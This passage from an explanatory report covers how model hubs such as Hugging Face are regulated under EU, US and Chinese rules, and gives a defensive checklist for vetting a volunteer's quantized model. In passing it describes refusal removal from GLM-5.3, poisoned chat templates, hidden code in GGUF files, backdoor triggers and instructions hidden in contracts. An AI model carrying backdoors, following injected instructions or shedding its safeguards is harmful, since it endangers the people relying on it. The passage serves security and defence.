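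The uploader's remaining GLM-5.3 version is gated, so users must accept conditions before downloading the files. A gate can discourage casual downloads and record who asked for access. It does little to restrict access if everyone who accepts the conditions is approved, and anyone who has the files can republish them without a gate.

Hugging Face has enforced other rules unevenly too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A ban on one hub can also lead users to move models to another. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, its users organized to copy them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

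### What the law requires of a hub

The EU's main law for online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does not require a hub to inspect every upload. A hosting service must let people report illegal content, and it can be liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act promptly. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of European politicians, criticizes the law for setting no fixed deadline for removal and for reserving its strongest duties for the largest platforms.

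Those platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Huang put Hugging Face's users at just over 18 million worldwide in September, so it is probably too small to qualify, although the DSA's count can include visitors without accounts.

New US and UK rules require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. These rules cover images, but a hub mostly hosts the models that make them. In July 2026, the campaign group AI Forensics reported that seven of the nine most used image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced a fake nude from a simple request. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

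The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems offered without reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The same day, the Commission used the DSA to request information about these apps from Google, Apple and Meta. Its announcement did not mention Hugging Face.

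The ban applies more clearly to a Space that edits images than to a repository of weights, because the Space is a working system and the weights need other software to run. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models too. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

### What developers owe under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that many.

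The duties fall on the provider, usually the developer who releases the model under its own name. If a developer uploads a model to another company's hub, the developer, not the hub, is the provider. The first upload to a public hub counts as placing the model on the EU market, even if the download is free and the developer is based outside the EU. But the law's definition requires a commercial activity, which may exclude many hobbyists.

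An open-source license removes some of these duties:

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Open-source provider | Provider of a model with "systemic risk," open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
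| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Only providers of models in this category have to look for dangerous behavior, so the provider of a small open model can meet all its duties under these rules without anyone testing the model's safety.

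Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the design and usage information, and cannot charge for access. The license cannot limit the model to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licenses have done. A developer can verify users' identities for security without losing the exemption, as long as this does not unfairly exclude people, for example by nationality.

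### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Very few people on the hub come close to that threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone who keeps the same network would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens uses 1/500,000 of that computation, and ordinary quantization involves no further training.

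If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original used, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Modifiers who pass the limit usually have to document only their own changes, but for a model with systemic risk, they take on the full safety duties.

The weakness of this approach is that a small amount of computing can make a model much more dangerous. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic only a few thousand dollars. The European Commission could argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, because the computing limit is only a guide. But its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the computing limit as the test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

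### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require its withdrawal from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a channel for companies to report developers whose models lack the required documentation, which could help someone who has built a product on such a model.

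The office cannot check many models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which help enforce other parts of the law, were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

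### The United States and China

The two main US state laws on advanced AI apply to developers, a category that does not include hubs that host models or people who quantize or lightly fine-tune them. California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, as The Paypers reported in November.

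Congress has not passed any of the three major federal proposals that Transformer described in December 2026. These proposals are also aimed mainly at companies that build advanced models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act could affect what appears on hubs because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model, presumably including one with open weights. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, but it is unclear how that would work after someone else has modified the model.

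China's draft export controls from October 2026 could affect the supply of new models. AsiaOne reported that they cover 23 AI technologies, exempt technology already public through open-source releases, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. Qwen and GLM models already on Hugging Face should therefore stay available, but future releases might need an export license. Because the licenses are meant to control exports, users could not rely on them to judge whether a model is safe.

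### Official advice for organizations that run models

The most directly relevant advice is the UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025 with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It recommends that organizations using a poorly documented model record why they chose it, assess the risks and add protections. Organizations should also repeat safety and performance tests on any released model they plan to use, instead of relying on the developer's results.

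US agencies give similar advice. *AI Data Security*, which the cybersecurity agency CISA published with the NCSC and other agencies in May 2025, recommends tracking where data came from and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes. The guidance mainly covers data, but the same methods work for model files. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 report from the US standards agency NIST, suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding system to limit the damage from malicious outputs.

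Some organizations will also have legal duties. From December 2, 2027, EU rules for high-risk uses will apply to systems such as those that rank job applicants. A company that builds a model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, even without modifying it, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU.

### Checking a volunteer's quantized model

Suppose a law firm wants to summarize contracts on its own server, so that clients' documents stay in the building. A volunteer on Hugging Face offers a 4-bit GGUF copy of a well-known chat model with 8 billion weights. A technician at the firm could check it in this order:

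1. Identify the source. The technician finds the original developer's page, checks the spelling of both account names, reads the licenses and looks for signatures. This takes about half an hour and can expose a lookalike account or a ban on commercial use. It cannot show that the volunteer is honest.
2. Pin the version. The technician records the commit hash and the file's checksum, then saves a copy on the firm's own storage. This takes minutes and prevents a later swap like Mir2k's new templates. It does not help if the chosen version is already malicious, and the firm will not receive fixes automatically.
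3. Prefer formats without code. The firm accepts the GGUF file but rejects pickle files, scripts and anything that needs `trust_remote_code`. This costs nothing here, though it would rule out some models with new designs. Because a GGUF file can still hide a program after the weights, the technician also rebuilds the file to remove any extra bytes.
4. Load it in isolation. The technician uses an up-to-date runtime on a virtual machine with no passwords, client files or network access. Setting this up might take half a day, but the firm can reuse it. Isolation limits the damage if the file exploits a flaw in the runtime. A quiet test proves little, because malicious code can stay inactive.
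5. Compare the template with the original. The technician extracts the chat template and the tokenizer's vocabulary and compares both with the developer's versions. This takes an hour or so, mostly to understand harmless differences. It would reveal the poisoned templates from November 2026 and an edited vocabulary entry, but nothing about the weights.
6. Compare outputs after conversion. The technician asks the copy and the full-precision original for facts such as the notice period in 200 old contracts. The original's weights need about 16 GB of memory, so the firm may have to borrow or rent a larger machine for a day. This can reveal damage from quantization. Even if the copy makes no new mistakes, it could still do so on up to about 1.5% of similar contracts, and a hidden trigger would probably not appear in the sample.
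7. Test behavior. Over a day or two, staff try harmful requests, questions the contract does not answer, and contracts with instructions to the model hidden in the text. They compare the results with the original's, which can show whether the copy has lost its refusals or invents more clauses. They are unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger.
8. Restrict permissions. The model needs to read one contract and return a summary, so the firm gives it no access to email, the web, a shell or other clients' files. Staff lose some convenience, because the model cannot file or send the summary itself. This limits the damage from anything the earlier checks missed, but a lawyer still has to catch a wrong summary.
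9. Watch for withdrawal. Each month, someone spends a few minutes checking whether the repository still exists, whether it has new warnings and whether the runtime needs a security update. The firm's saved copy will keep working if Hugging Face disables the original, so otherwise nobody may notice. This check cannot reveal a problem that no one has reported.

The firm may find it simpler to quantize the model itself. The technician would download the developer's safetensors files and convert them with llama.cpp, which usually takes less than an hour on an ordinary computer for a model this small. The firm would no longer have to trust the volunteer and could use the developer's own template and tokenizer. It would still need to test the quantized model and restrict its permissions, because quantization can weaken refusals or activate a backdoor in the original weights.
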